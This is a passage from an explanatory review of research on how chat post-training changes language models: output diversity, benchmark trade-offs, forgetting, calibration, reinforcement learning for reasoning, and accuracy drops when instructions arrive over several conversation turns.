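| Template | Bare | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
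| Bare | Bare | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

Yun and colleagues say that training without the template preserves about as much variety as removing it afterwards, but this holds only for WritingPrompts. On the other two tasks, the model that never saw a template was nearly as repetitive as the one that always used it. Some of the variety from a bare prompt may come from giving the model an input that doesn't match its training. If so, models trained without chat markers might learn to respond to bare requests just as repetitively.

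### Why models settle on typical answers

Zhang and colleagues think that much of the loss comes from the people who rate answers. They argue that people tend to prefer familiar and predictable text even when it is no better, and call this typicality bias. They model a rater's score as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α ln π_ref(y | x) + ε(x),

where r_true is the answer's real quality, π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the base model gives it, and ε is noise. A positive α means that typical answers get extra credit. To estimate α, they took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompts that raters had judged equally correct, and compared how helpful the raters had found them. With one base model as the reference, α was 0.57, and with another it was 0.65.

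They then put this score into the RLHF objective from earlier, E[r] − β · D. The model that maximises it satisfies

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

For answers of equal quality, the exponential factor is the same, so training raises the base model's probabilities to a power γ above 1 and rescales them. Suppose a base model chooses among four themes that raters consider equally good, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and that α = 2β, which makes γ = 3. The cubes are 0.064, 0.027, 0.008 and 0.001, and rescaling them gives 0.64, 0.27, 0.08 and 0.01. The effective number of themes, e^H, falls from 3.6 to 2.4. Better reward models wouldn't fix this, because the bias is in the ratings they learn from.

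Typicality bias can't be the only cause, because training on sample answers, which uses no such ratings, also reduces variety. The samples can be repetitive. One model often wrote about a character called Elias and a lighthouse, which Hamilton and Mimno traced to 3,053 stories in its post-training data (cited in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, 2026).

The bias also doesn't explain why removing a few markers restores some variety. Yun and colleagues attribute this to the template acting as a strong cue, which fits the view of the assistant as one character among many. They measured the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities over the first 50 tokens of its answers. Entropy was lower with the template from early in the answer, which suggests that the template affects the choice of subject and opening as well as the later wording.

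### How much the extra variety is worth

Nonsense can raise a diversity score. If the ten weaver metaphors in the earlier example were replaced with ten unrelated scraps of text, each counted as its own theme, the effective number of themes would rise from 1.65 to 2.6, but the user would have fewer usable metaphors. This is a risk without a template. In their main experiment, Kwon and Zou gave sixteen chat models short openings such as "Actually," with no template, and 6.8% of the outputs broke down into repeated phrases. The rate ranged from 1.9% for DeepSeek models to 10.3% for Qwen models. Many of the repeated phrases were polite ones such as "let me know", left over from the models' chat training.

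Peeperkorn and colleagues guard against this problem by comparing the models' stories with human ones. Precision is the share of a model's stories that fall within the range of the human stories, and recall is the share of human stories that fall within the range of the model's. Post-training raised precision and lowered recall, so the chat models' stories more often resembled human writing but covered less of its range. Random text wouldn't help a base model cover more human stories, so the fall in recall is better evidence of a real loss than a lower diversity score alone would be.

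The trade suits many users, who ask once and want one good answer. The template also did better when Yun and colleagues had a model answer 805 general questions up to 32 times each and used a reward model to pick the best attempt. It beat the bare prompt at every number of attempts, even though variety might be expected to help when only the best answer is kept. This result is not decisive, because a reward model trained on human preferences may favor typical answers, as the raters do. Jiang and colleagues found that reward models match human ratings less well on answers that individual raters disagree about, and such answers are probably common in creative writing.

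More variety isn't always better, and post-training doesn't always reduce it too far. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that some models' outputs are more varied than the texts they should imitate. Increasing variety also doesn't always lower quality. Peeperkorn and colleagues averaged the next-token log-probabilities of each chat model and its base model, which made the stories more varied for four of the five pairs without lowering precision. This method requires both models' weights, which users of commercial models rarely have.

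### Asking for variety

Most people can't remove the template from a commercial chat model, and telling the model to be creative doesn't reliably restore the variety. When Yun and colleagues tried this within the template, the diversity score on WritingPrompts rose only from 0.33 to 0.34, compared with 0.48 for the bare prompt. Travel recommendations became more varied than with the bare prompt, but book recommendations became much less varied than before.

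Zhang and colleagues had more success by asking for several answers at once. In their method, Verbalized Sampling, they ask the model for five responses, each with a probability, and tell it to sample at random from the full range of possible responses or from the unlikely ones. They reason that even a model that always gives the most typical answer will give a typical distribution when asked for one, and that this should be close to the distribution it learned before post-training. In one example, three ordinary requests for a story beginning "Without a goodbye" all produced stories about a woman named Elara who had vanished and left her side of the bed cold. Verbalized Sampling produced stories about a farewell email from an old friend, the death of the last star and a DJ who collapses mid-song.

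In the creative writing tests, the method raised diversity scores by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. After DPO, the 70-billion-parameter model kept about two-thirds of the base model's variety with the method and about a quarter with ordinary requests. The larger models tested gained more diversity than the smaller ones and lost less quality. The models stayed in the chat format throughout, so the template alone can't have prevented this variety. Similarly, GPT-4o could play good chess without leaving its template.

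It is less clear that the probabilities are what helps. Zhang and colleagues also tried simply asking for a list of five, and had people rate how different pairs of answers were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One answer per request | List of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

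The list accounts for nearly all the gain for jokes, about a third for poems and almost none for stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares the two approaches on simple questions with many correct answers. With up to 100 answers per question, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possibilities when asked for all the answers it could give, and 77.6% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. Asking for probabilities may therefore be worthwhile for stories and poems but not for listing facts.

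Zhang and colleagues tested no models newer than 2025, and published tests of the method on the leading models of 2026 are hard to find. Larger models gained more in 2025, so the method may work better now, but post-training may also have reduced variety by a different amount in newer models. Post-trained models still seem to lack variety. *PRISM* (2026), which proposes another way to increase it, describes them as returning to a small set of familiar answers.

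## What training for chat costs and adds

Variety matters less when a question has one right answer, as in arithmetic or a test of general knowledge. Researchers can then compare a base model with its chat version by counting right answers. Here too, the comparison is fairest when each model gets a format that suits it.

### InstructGPT and the alignment tax

The best-known early comparison is between OpenAI's base model GPT-3 and InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT made from GPT-3. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3 on sample answers to about 13,000 prompts and then used RLHF. Their contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to answers from GPT-3 with 175 billion.

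The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 received a carefully written prompt with examples. Taking 50% as no preference, the better prompt closed 14 points of a 35-point gap, so the plain request had limited GPT-3 but accounted for less than half of the gap. Many of the test prompts came from customers using earlier InstructGPT models, which could have disadvantaged GPT-3, but the results were similar on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising a given text, InstructGPT also invented information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%).

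However, its scores fell on several public benchmarks, including SQuAD and DROP, which test comprehension of a passage; HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most likely continuation of a description; and a test of French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax" and worried it would give people a reason to use more capable models that don't follow their users' intentions.

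They reduced the tax by mixing ordinary pre-training text into the reinforcement learning. In the notation used earlier, the training then tries to make

E[r(x, y)] − β · D(π ‖ π_ref) + λ · E[log π(z)]

as large as possible, where z is a piece of pre-training text and λ sets how much predicting it counts. This reduced the losses on every benchmark without making contractors like the answers less, and the score on HellaSwag rose above GPT-3's. The model still trailed GPT-3 on DROP, SQuAD and translation. Raising β, the price of drifting from the starting model, worked less well. It lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the scores on DROP and SQuAD.

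### Base and chat models on mathematics

Results for newer models are less consistent. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) compared eight open base models, from 0.6 billion to a trillion weights, with their chat versions. It counted a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts was right. For five of the pairs, the table shows the chat model's score minus the base model's, in percentage points, on GSM8K (school-level word problems), Math-500 (harder mathematics) and MedCalc (clinical calculations).

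| Model | GSM8K, no examples | GSM8K, eight examples | Math-500 | MedCalc, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | +5.2 | +7.4 | +38.2 | −33.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | −30.7 | +1.2 | −10.8 | −9.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | −32.7 | −3.9 | +7.2 | −6.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −26.7 | −1.3 | +5.4 | +2.8 |
| Kimi K2 | −31.2 | −2.1 | +0.4 | −6.1 |

The four larger chat models gained 26 to 33 points when the prompt included eight worked examples. Their weights could already solve the problems, so their low scores in the first column reflect the lack of examples in the prompt rather than severe damage from chat training.

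The test also treated the two kinds of model differently. Chat models had to put their reasoning and answer into JSON, a strict data format, while base models wrote freely and a small helper model picked out the answer. Munjal and colleagues also sampled the chat models at a temperature of 0.05, at which 20 answers to the same question are nearly identical, whereas each of a base model's 20 attempts began with a different first token. The base models therefore had close to 20 separate attempts at each question, compared with little more than one for the chat models. Munjal and colleagues leave a test with identical sampling to future work. Until someone runs it, the large gaps on GSM8K are weak evidence of which weights reason better.

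The Math-500 results depend on the program that marks the answers. Qwen3 14B's base model leads by 10.8 points, but by only 0.8 with a different program. One program rejected a correct answer of ¼ because the model typeset the fraction with an unexpected command. Marking differences can't explain most of Llama 3 3B's 38-point gain, which is still 31 points with the other program. Chat training probably helps small models most on this test.

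On MedCalc, the base model did better in six of the eight pairs when the prompt had no examples. But some of these figures look wrong, because the base versions of Llama 3 3B and SmolLM 3B have identical scores to two decimal places in six of the seven question categories. The results for the larger models don't have this problem, but they come from the same unequal set-up.

### Counting what a model forgets

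Average scores can hide large changes, because a model may lose some right answers while it gains others. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) therefore compared models question by question in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*. They counted a change from right to wrong as forgetting, and a change from wrong to right as backward transfer.

Many of their tests are multiple-choice, so they subtract the changes that lucky guessing would produce. If a model has accuracy a before training and b afterwards on questions with m options, and guesses at random when it doesn't know, chance alone should turn

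(1 − a)/(m − 1) · (1 − b)

of the answers from right to wrong. Suppose accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%, with 18% of the answers turning wrong and 8% turning right. The 20% of wrong answers before training imply about 6.7% of lucky ones, since a random guess is wrong three times for every time it is right. After training, 30% of answers are wrong, so about 2% of all answers should go from lucky to wrong. Corrected forgetting is then 16%. The same correction applies to the gains and reduces them to 6%. A drop of 10 points in the average would have concealed both figures.

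Harmon and colleagues applied this method to nearly 30 pairs of models on about 100 sets of questions. They gave base models a few examples to show the format, and used the chat template for chat models if one existed. They call forgetting below 10% low and above 20% high. Chat training of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models caused low to moderate forgetting overall, with the largest losses on questions about culture and general knowledge. The same models gained many right answers in mathematics. Training base models to reason led to even larger gains in mathematics and logic, with similar forgetting. Larger models generally forgot less.

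Knowledge that a model has forgotten in this sense may still be in its weights. Harmon and colleagues point out that another prompt may recover a lost answer, and that many gains probably reflect easier access to what the base model already knew. They found that some chat models trained heavily on code answered with a number when the test required the letter of an option, or put the answer inside a Python program. A strict marker would count those answers as forgotten. The losses in culture and knowledge are more likely to be real, because they appear across several model families, but the counts alone can't prove it.

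If chat training suppresses some abilities, weakening it might bring them back. Irsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Improving Instruct Models for Free* by scaling down the strength of instruction tuning, which produces models between the base and chat versions. Across several model families and sizes, weaker tuning improved results on classic language tasks with a few examples in the prompt, but it also made the models somewhat worse at following instructions. Full chat training may therefore not be best for a user who can supply good examples.

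Harmon and colleagues had less success when they averaged the weights of three specialised models with those of their base models. Even a small share of base weights made two of the three worse, one severely. The researchers suspect that heavy training had moved these models too far from their base versions for averaging to work. Partial adaptation may therefore suit ordinary chat models better than models with long specialised training.

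Further training for a particular profession can also make chat models lose abilities. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) trained seven chat models further on legal or medical material, then measured what the models could do with a good prompt, how they behaved by default and how reliably they carried out instructions. After legal training, one Qwen model with 80 billion weights kept its scores for factual knowledge and instruction following but lost 16.4% on tests in other languages. Llama and Gemma models trained on sample answers also wrote much shorter responses, with verbosity falling by 36% and 39%.

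Training on sample answers caused much more damage than DPO in a controlled comparison by Thede and colleagues, with an average loss of 12.7% compared with less than 3%. But in the results for stories, DPO reduced variety at least as much as sample answers did. Replacing half-legal training data with general data didn't reliably help. These experiments start from chat models, so they can't measure the losses from the original chat training. They do show that a stable score on a knowledge test is weak evidence that nothing else has changed.

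### Confidence after post-training

Training for chat can also make a model's probabilities less reliable, even if it still gets the same answers right. When a model is well calibrated, its probabilities match how often it is correct. For example, about 70% of the answers it gives a 70% probability are right. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that the base model was well calibrated on a set of multiple-choice questions and that post-training made it much less so.

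The power rule from the discussion of typical answers shows how this could happen. Suppose a calibrated base model gives two answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and post-training raises these to the power 3 and rescales them. The new probabilities are about 0.93 and 0.07. The more likely answer is the same and is still right 70% of the time, but the model now gives it a probability of 93%. A user could reverse this by sampling at a temperature of 3 if post-training changed every probability in the same way, but in practice the change is unlikely to be so uniform.

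InstructGPT also showed signs of added certainty. On two tests of social bias, Ouyang and colleagues found that models told to be respectful seemed more certain of their choices, whether or not those choices were stereotyped. Yet InstructGPT could hedge too much in its wording. Asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the hedging came from their instructions to contractors to reward humility about uncertain answers. The caution in a chat model's wording is therefore a poor guide to the probabilities the model assigns.

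### New reasoning or more reliable reasoning

When developers reward a model for correct final answers in mathematics, it usually gets more problems right on the first try. Researchers disagree about whether the model has learned to solve new problems or has only become more consistent on problems it could already solve sometimes.

Researchers try to tell these apart with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right:

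pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

Here n is the number of answers sampled, c is the number that are correct, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct answer. Suppose a model gets a problem right in 2 of 100 samples. At k = 1, the formula gives 1 − 98/100 = 2%. At k = 50, the fraction is the chance that both correct answers are among the 50 left out, which is 50/100 × 49/99 ≈ 0.25. Pass@50 is therefore about 75%.

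Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@50 at the same time, as these invented results for two problems show:

| | Problem A, correct samples | Problem B, correct samples | Average pass@1 | Average pass@50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40 of 100 | 2 of 100 | 21% | 88% |
| After training | 90 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 45% | 50% |

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) summarises results that Yue and colleagues reported in 2025. Reinforcement learning raised the success rate on a single attempt (pass@1), but base models overtook the trained models when each had hundreds of attempts per problem. The base models could solve nearly all the problems that the trained models could. On two mathematics tests, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem, only 0–1% of the problems were solved by the trained model alone.

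*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) offers an explanation. Standard reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led to a correct sample. If a model never produces a correct answer to a problem, there is nothing to reward, so it learns nothing from the hardest problems.

Success at very large values of k is an imperfect measure of reasoning, though. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics contest, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Base models don't guess at random, but some of their successes after many attempts could be luck, so a good test has to check the reasoning as well as the answer.

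*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) raises a different objection. The researchers selected problems that a base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts and found that some became solvable during reinforcement learning. They argue that overtraining can lower overall pass@256 even while the model learns to solve new problems. Some of the newly solved problems could be due to chance. A base model that solves a problem 0.2% of the time will fail 256 times in a row about 60% of the time, and would then have a 40% chance of solving it in another 256 attempts. Their second experiment is stronger evidence. When they trained only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

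Longer training may also help. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites ProRL, a 2025 method that prolongs reinforcement learning. Its developers claim that the trained model can solve problems the base model couldn't, even with extensive sampling. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, ProRL kept extending what models could solve on some difficult coding tasks and unfamiliar problems, but its gains leveled off on others.

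Yang examined 20 models trained by reinforcement learning, with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. He compared them with their starting models, giving each eight attempts per problem, and divided the gain in pass@1 into three parts:

- Finishing means reaching an answer before the limit on output length.
- Reliability means being right more often once finished.
- Reach means solving problems that the starting model finished eight times and always got wrong, minus the reverse.

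With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change. Much of this was due to the limit itself, which is set outside the model's weights and had hidden an ability the starting models already had. On problems where reinforcement learning had helped at 4,000 tokens, the starting models scored 0.44 at that limit and 0.80 with 64,000 tokens, above the trained models' 0.68.

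Where the starting models usually finished in time, most of the gain was in reliability. Reach never added more than 2.1 percentage points on any of the four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, and five held up when he sampled more answers or read the solutions. In another check on physics problems, he searched other samples from the starting models for the 26 steps that had made the trained model's solutions succeed, and found them all. Training seems to have made the models more consistent at using steps they could already produce.

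This is strong evidence about these models. But the starting models had already learned from other models' outputs to reason at length, and the comparison leaves out anything they gained at that stage. Yang's results therefore don't show that a plain base model can do everything its reasoning version can.

Other recent results are mixed. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a base model solved 20 of 30 problems in 64 attempts, and the version trained by reinforcement learning solved 19. The difference of one problem means little, but the trained model solved none of the ten problems that the base model had failed to solve. The developer canceled a longer training run because of this, although he had not tested a method like ProRL. In *Of Chains and Gains* (2026), models trained to judge the quality of images still outperformed their base models even at 512 attempts. Base models have probably seen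 far more worked mathematics than careful ratings of images, so reinforcement learning would have more to teach them about judging images.

Studies of the models' internal activity disagree as well. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 features linked to reasoning that were absent early in training and then grew steadily. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) attributes the gains to changes in the final choice of output, because the model's internal representation of arithmetic errors stayed much the same. The two studies looked at different features, so both could be right.

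*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) offers a way to reconcile many of these findings. Models adapt mostly by relying on what the base model has already learned, so they improve more on easy problems than on hard ones. Training on hard problems can add new solutions, but the model may forget easier ones at the same time, which hides the gain in an overall pass@k score. Harmon and colleagues counted gains and losses separately for this reason. On present evidence, reinforcement learning in mathematics mostly makes existing ability more reliable, though it probably adds some new ability too.

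### From small open models to frontier systems

Most of these experiments use open models far smaller than the leading commercial systems, because a comparison needs both the base and the chat weights, and companies rarely release the base versions of their best models. The effect of chat training varies with size even among open models. On Math-500, it added 38 points to Llama 3 3B but only 0.4 to Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights. A loss or gain measured on a small model may therefore be quite different in a large one.

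Frontier systems also get much of their skill as agents from practice in interactive environments after pre-training. Ordinary text contains many worked mathematics problems but few complete records of someone using tools, noticing a mistake and correcting it over hundreds of steps. A study of short mathematics problems can't show how much this practice adds.

The distinction between reliability and new ability also matters less on long tasks, because small differences per step add up, as they did with illegal moves in chess. If a job takes 200 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish fewer than one in a billion attempts (0.9²⁰⁰). Even 1,024 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If training raises the success rate per step to 99.5%, the model will finish about 37% of the time. Training can therefore make the whole job possible without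 teaching the model any step it couldn't already perform.

Real agents can often recover from mistakes, so the numbers exaggerate the effect. Still, a user who went back to the base model to avoid the drawbacks of chat training would probably lose much of this reliability. A clever completion prompt might get a base model to produce a forgotten fact or a more varied story, but it is much less likely to get it to complete hundreds of dependent steps.

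## Instructions given at once and over several turns

Small errors can also build up in an ordinary conversation, because users often add requirements one message at a time and the model's earlier replies are part of the input for each new one. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much worse models do when they receive an instruction in pieces. The study first circulated in May 2025, so its models date from that spring or earlier.

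### One instruction in five messages

The researchers took instructions from existing tests and had a language model cut each one into "shards", pieces that each add one item of information. Two of the researchers then reviewed every set of shards by hand. One instruction, a school maths problem, is about a boy called Jay getting ready for a snowball fight. The right-hand column shows what a careful reader could work out after each message.

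| Turn | The user's message | What follows from it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight? | Nothing yet |
| 2 | He's preparing for a snowball fight with his sister. | Still nothing |
| 3 | He can make 20 snowballs per hour. | His speed, but not his target |
| 4 | He's trying to get to 60 total. | 3 hours, if no snowballs melt |
| 5 | The problem is that 2 melt every 15 minutes. | 5 hours |

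Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and loses 8, a net gain of 12 an hour, so he needs 5 hours to have 60. A model that answers after the fourth message will probably give 3 hours, which ignores the losses, and then has to abandon that answer.

In four of the six tasks, a second model, GPT-4o-mini, plays the user. It has the full list of pieces and reveals at most one per turn, reworded to fit the conversation so far. Its instructions describe a lazy user in a hurry. If the tested model asks about something that isn't on the list, the simulated user says it doesn't know. The tested model isn't told that more details are coming. Laban and colleagues read a sample of the conversations and judged about 98% of them valid.

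They compared these conversations with two single-message versions of the same task: the original instruction, and a control that put all the pieces into one bulleted list. If splitting the instruction had lost information or made the wording confusing, scores would fall in the control too.

The tasks were writing Python functions, database queries and tool calls, solving maths problems, captioning tables, and summarising documents with citations. The fifteen models ranged from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of Google's best. With about 100 instructions per task and ten runs of each version, this came to more than 200,000 conversations.

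### The size of the drop

The table averages the published scores over all the models that did each task.

| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in one list | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 72 | 66 | 51 |
| Database queries | 88 | 81 | 36 |
| Tool calls | 90 | 89 | 51 |
| Maths problems | 87 | 86 | 60 |
| Table captions | 36 | 36 | 24 |
| Summaries | 22 | 21 | 14 |

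On average, models kept 95.1% of their original score in the control, so most of the loss in the last column must come from how the information arrived. Laban and colleagues had already discarded any instruction whose list version scored below 80% of the original in a trial, so the first two columns were bound to be fairly close. But that doesn't affect the comparison between the list and the conversation, which use the same pieces. The scoring even favored the conversation, because a model could answer after every message and its best attempt counted.

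"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" gives two figures for the drop in performance that don't match. The abstract reports an average drop of 39%, while the introduction describes a fall of 25 points, from 90% to 65%, or about 28% in relative terms.

The 39% follows from the published scores. For each model and task, Laban and colleagues divided the score for one piece per turn by the score for the original instruction, then averaged each model's ratios. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, kept 70% of its score on Python functions, 37% on tool calls and 64.5% over all six tasks. The average over the fifteen models is 61%, a loss of 39%. The introduction's figures of 90 and 65 match no average in the results. The first and last columns of the table average about 66 and 39, a fall of about 26 points, or again about 40%. The introduction's drop in points is therefore roughly right, but its starting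 level is too high. A score of 90% is typical of strong models on the four tasks with right-or-wrong answers.

Some rankings also reversed. On tool calls, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97.8 and Llama 3.3 70B scored 95.0 when given the original instruction all at once, but they scored 36.3 and 71.0 respectively when given it one piece per turn.

### Good runs and bad runs

Laban and colleagues ran every instruction ten times to find out whether models had become less able or less consistent. If S is the set of ten scores, they define

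aptitude = P₉₀(S) and unreliability = P₉₀(S) − P₁₀(S),

where P₉₀ and P₁₀ are the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude is what a model achieves in a good run, and unreliability is the gap between a good run and a bad one. Between the original instruction and one piece per turn, average aptitude fell from about 76 to 65, a loss of about 15%. Average unreliability rose from about 24 to 50, an increase of 112%.

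More capable models were also more consistent when given the original instruction at once, but nearly all the models were about equally unreliable when given one piece per turn. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost 36% and 39% of their scores, much like the others. A chat program that deletes a model's private reasoning after each reply may also reduce the benefit of that reasoning.

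Laban and colleagues conclude that most of the drop comes from lost reliability, but their measures exaggerate the contrast. On a task with right-or-wrong answers, ten runs can come out like this:

| Right answers in ten runs | Average score | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 8 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model could go from eight right answers to two without changing either measure. Aptitude is lenient in the same way as pass@k, since a couple of successes earn a full score. The small loss of aptitude means models can often still solve the task when a conversation goes well, but such conversations may be rare.

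### How conversations go wrong

In one of the published conversations, the user asks Llama 3.1 8B for the total calories in Andrew's pastries. The model immediately invents four kinds of pastry, including a chocolate croissant, and estimates the calories in each. When the user mentions 200 mini cinnamon rolls and 300 mini blueberry muffins, the model adds them to its invented list. It eventually calculates 40,000 calories for the rolls and 45,000 for the muffins, both correct, but it never sums the two, and its final answer is 45,000 instead of 85,000.

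Early answers like this one are associated with low scores. On Python functions and maths problems, conversations in which the model first answered in the first fifth of the turns scored 30.9 on average. The average rose steadily as first answers came later, reaching 64.4 for those in the last fifth. Some of this difference may be an artefact of how the timing was measured. A conversation stops as soon as an answer is right, so a correct first answer always comes in the final turn. If Laban and colleagues divided by the number of turns that actually took place, every correct first answer would count as late, however few turns came before it.

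Models also tend to keep material from their earlier attempts. In four of the tasks, the last answer in a long conversation was 20% to 300% longer than an answer to a single message. Even correct Python functions were 27% longer, which suggests that parts of earlier guesses remained in them.

Information from the middle of a conversation gets less attention. In the summary task, the user supplies new documents with each message. After eight messages, 20% of the citations went to documents from the last message, 13% to documents from the first, and only 8% to documents from each of the second and third.

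These patterns come from transcripts, so they can't prove what caused the failures. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, directly tested one possible cause, that models build on their own earlier mistakes. They took finished conversations, replaced all the model's replies except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write a new final answer to the same user messages. This raised scores by an average of 2.7 points out of 100 over 2,973 conversations. In a smaller set, filler of the same length as the original replies helped as much as "Acknowledged" did (about 7 points in both cases), so the benefit didn't come simply from a shorter text.

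Li and colleagues then took 237 conversations that had gone clearly worse than the single-message version and blanked one reply at a time. In 63.7% of them, blanking at least one reply improved the result. This figure probably overstates the effect of the replies, because each conversation gave the researchers about six chances to find an improvement. They had also picked conversations that went badly, and some of these would have improved even if rerun unchanged.

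A model's earlier replies can still cause obvious errors in particular cases. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes a real chat in which the user asked for code using UMAP, a method for simplifying complex data, and later asked for t-SNE instead. The model carried over a setting from its UMAP code, which caused a bug. Without its previous reply in the context, it wrote correct code.

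### Repeating the pieces and starting again

Laban and colleagues tried several remedies on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Two of them repeat what the user has already said. These are average scores on the four tasks with right-or-wrong answers:

| How the instruction arrives | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one list | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
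| One new piece per turn, with all earlier pieces repeated | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, then a final message with all of them | 66.5 | 76.6 |

Repeating the earlier pieces of the instructions in every message recovered 31% of the lost performance for GPT-4o-mini and 18% for GPT-4o. Repeating all of them once, in a final message, recovered about half, but developers of a real product can't know in advance which message will be the last.

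That final message gives the model the same information as the single list, yet GPT-4o scored 14 points lower with it. The main difference is the conversation above the message, so earlier replies seem to hurt performance even when one message contains everything the model needs. This effect looks bigger than the one Li and colleagues found, but they left the user's pieces scattered over several turns and tested mostly newer models. To perform well, a model may need both a complete instruction and a conversation with no earlier replies.

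When Laban and colleagues told GPT-4o in the system prompt that users might leave things out and that it could ask for clarification, its average score rose only from 59.1 to 60.2. Its Python score rose by almost 7 points, but its tool-call score fell by 6.

Lowering the temperature made GPT-4o much more reliable only when the instructions came in a single message. At the lowest setting, its unreliability on the original instructions fell from 17.8 to 2.8. When the instructions were given one piece per turn, it was still about 30, even with the simulated user at the lowest setting too. A small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

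Laban and colleagues therefore advise users to ask the model to summarize everything they have told it, then paste the summary into a new conversation. If the summary is complete, it is equivalent to the single list in the table, which scored over 30 points higher than the conversation.

*Found in Conversation* (2026) describes another option for developers, which is to train models to hold back while details are missing and then answer as they would have if given the whole instruction at once. It tests this method on five models and calls this kind of failure "largely closeable". In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) leave the model unchanged and add a mediator that uses past interactions to rewrite the user's messages as explicit instructions. They report that this significantly reduces the performance drop in a range of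 models. A chat product without such a layer could therefore be limiting its model, in the sense defined at the start.

### Models from GPT-5 onward

The drop persists in newer models but seems somewhat smaller. Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found a drop of 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. The Decoder describes the 33% as a drop from performance with the single list, whereas the original 39% was a drop from performance with the original instruction. If so, a couple of points of the improvement may come from the easier comparison.

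In September 2026, Li and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3-14B and the older GPT-4o on the same six tasks. The size of the drop varied a lot between models and tasks, and a high score on single messages didn't predict a small drop. In 977 of 2,989 comparisons, about a third, the model either succeeded with the full instruction and failed when it came in pieces, or lost at least 10 points on a task with graded scores. That count doesn't subtract the cases in which the model did better with the pieces. They scored only the final answer, so their results aren't directly comparable with the 39%.

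The effect extends to factual questions, though it looks milder there. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested ten models on five sets of questions. When the models had no access to documents, their average F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer, fell 17%, from 0.230 to 0.190. Letting them look up documents improved the answers but didn't close the gap.

### Whether conversation itself is to blame

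When a user reveals an instruction piece by piece, the conversation has several turns and the model has to reply before it has the whole instruction. Laban and colleagues separated these two factors in a small translation test. The user supplied a German document two sentences at a time, and after each message the model translated everything it had received so far. GPT-4o scored 40.9 this way and 35.9 with the whole document at once, and GPT-4o-mini scored almost the same both ways. Having several turns therefore didn't hurt performance in this test, where later messages didn't change the earlier answers.

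Missing information is probably the larger problem, and it could cause trouble in any interface. A programmer who starts from half a specification will also have to redo some work. All three versions of the main test used a chat format, so the results can't show that the format lowered the scores. A fairer test of chat would also give a model the same pieces, in the same order, in a growing document without user and assistant turns. Human scores would help too, as a comparison.

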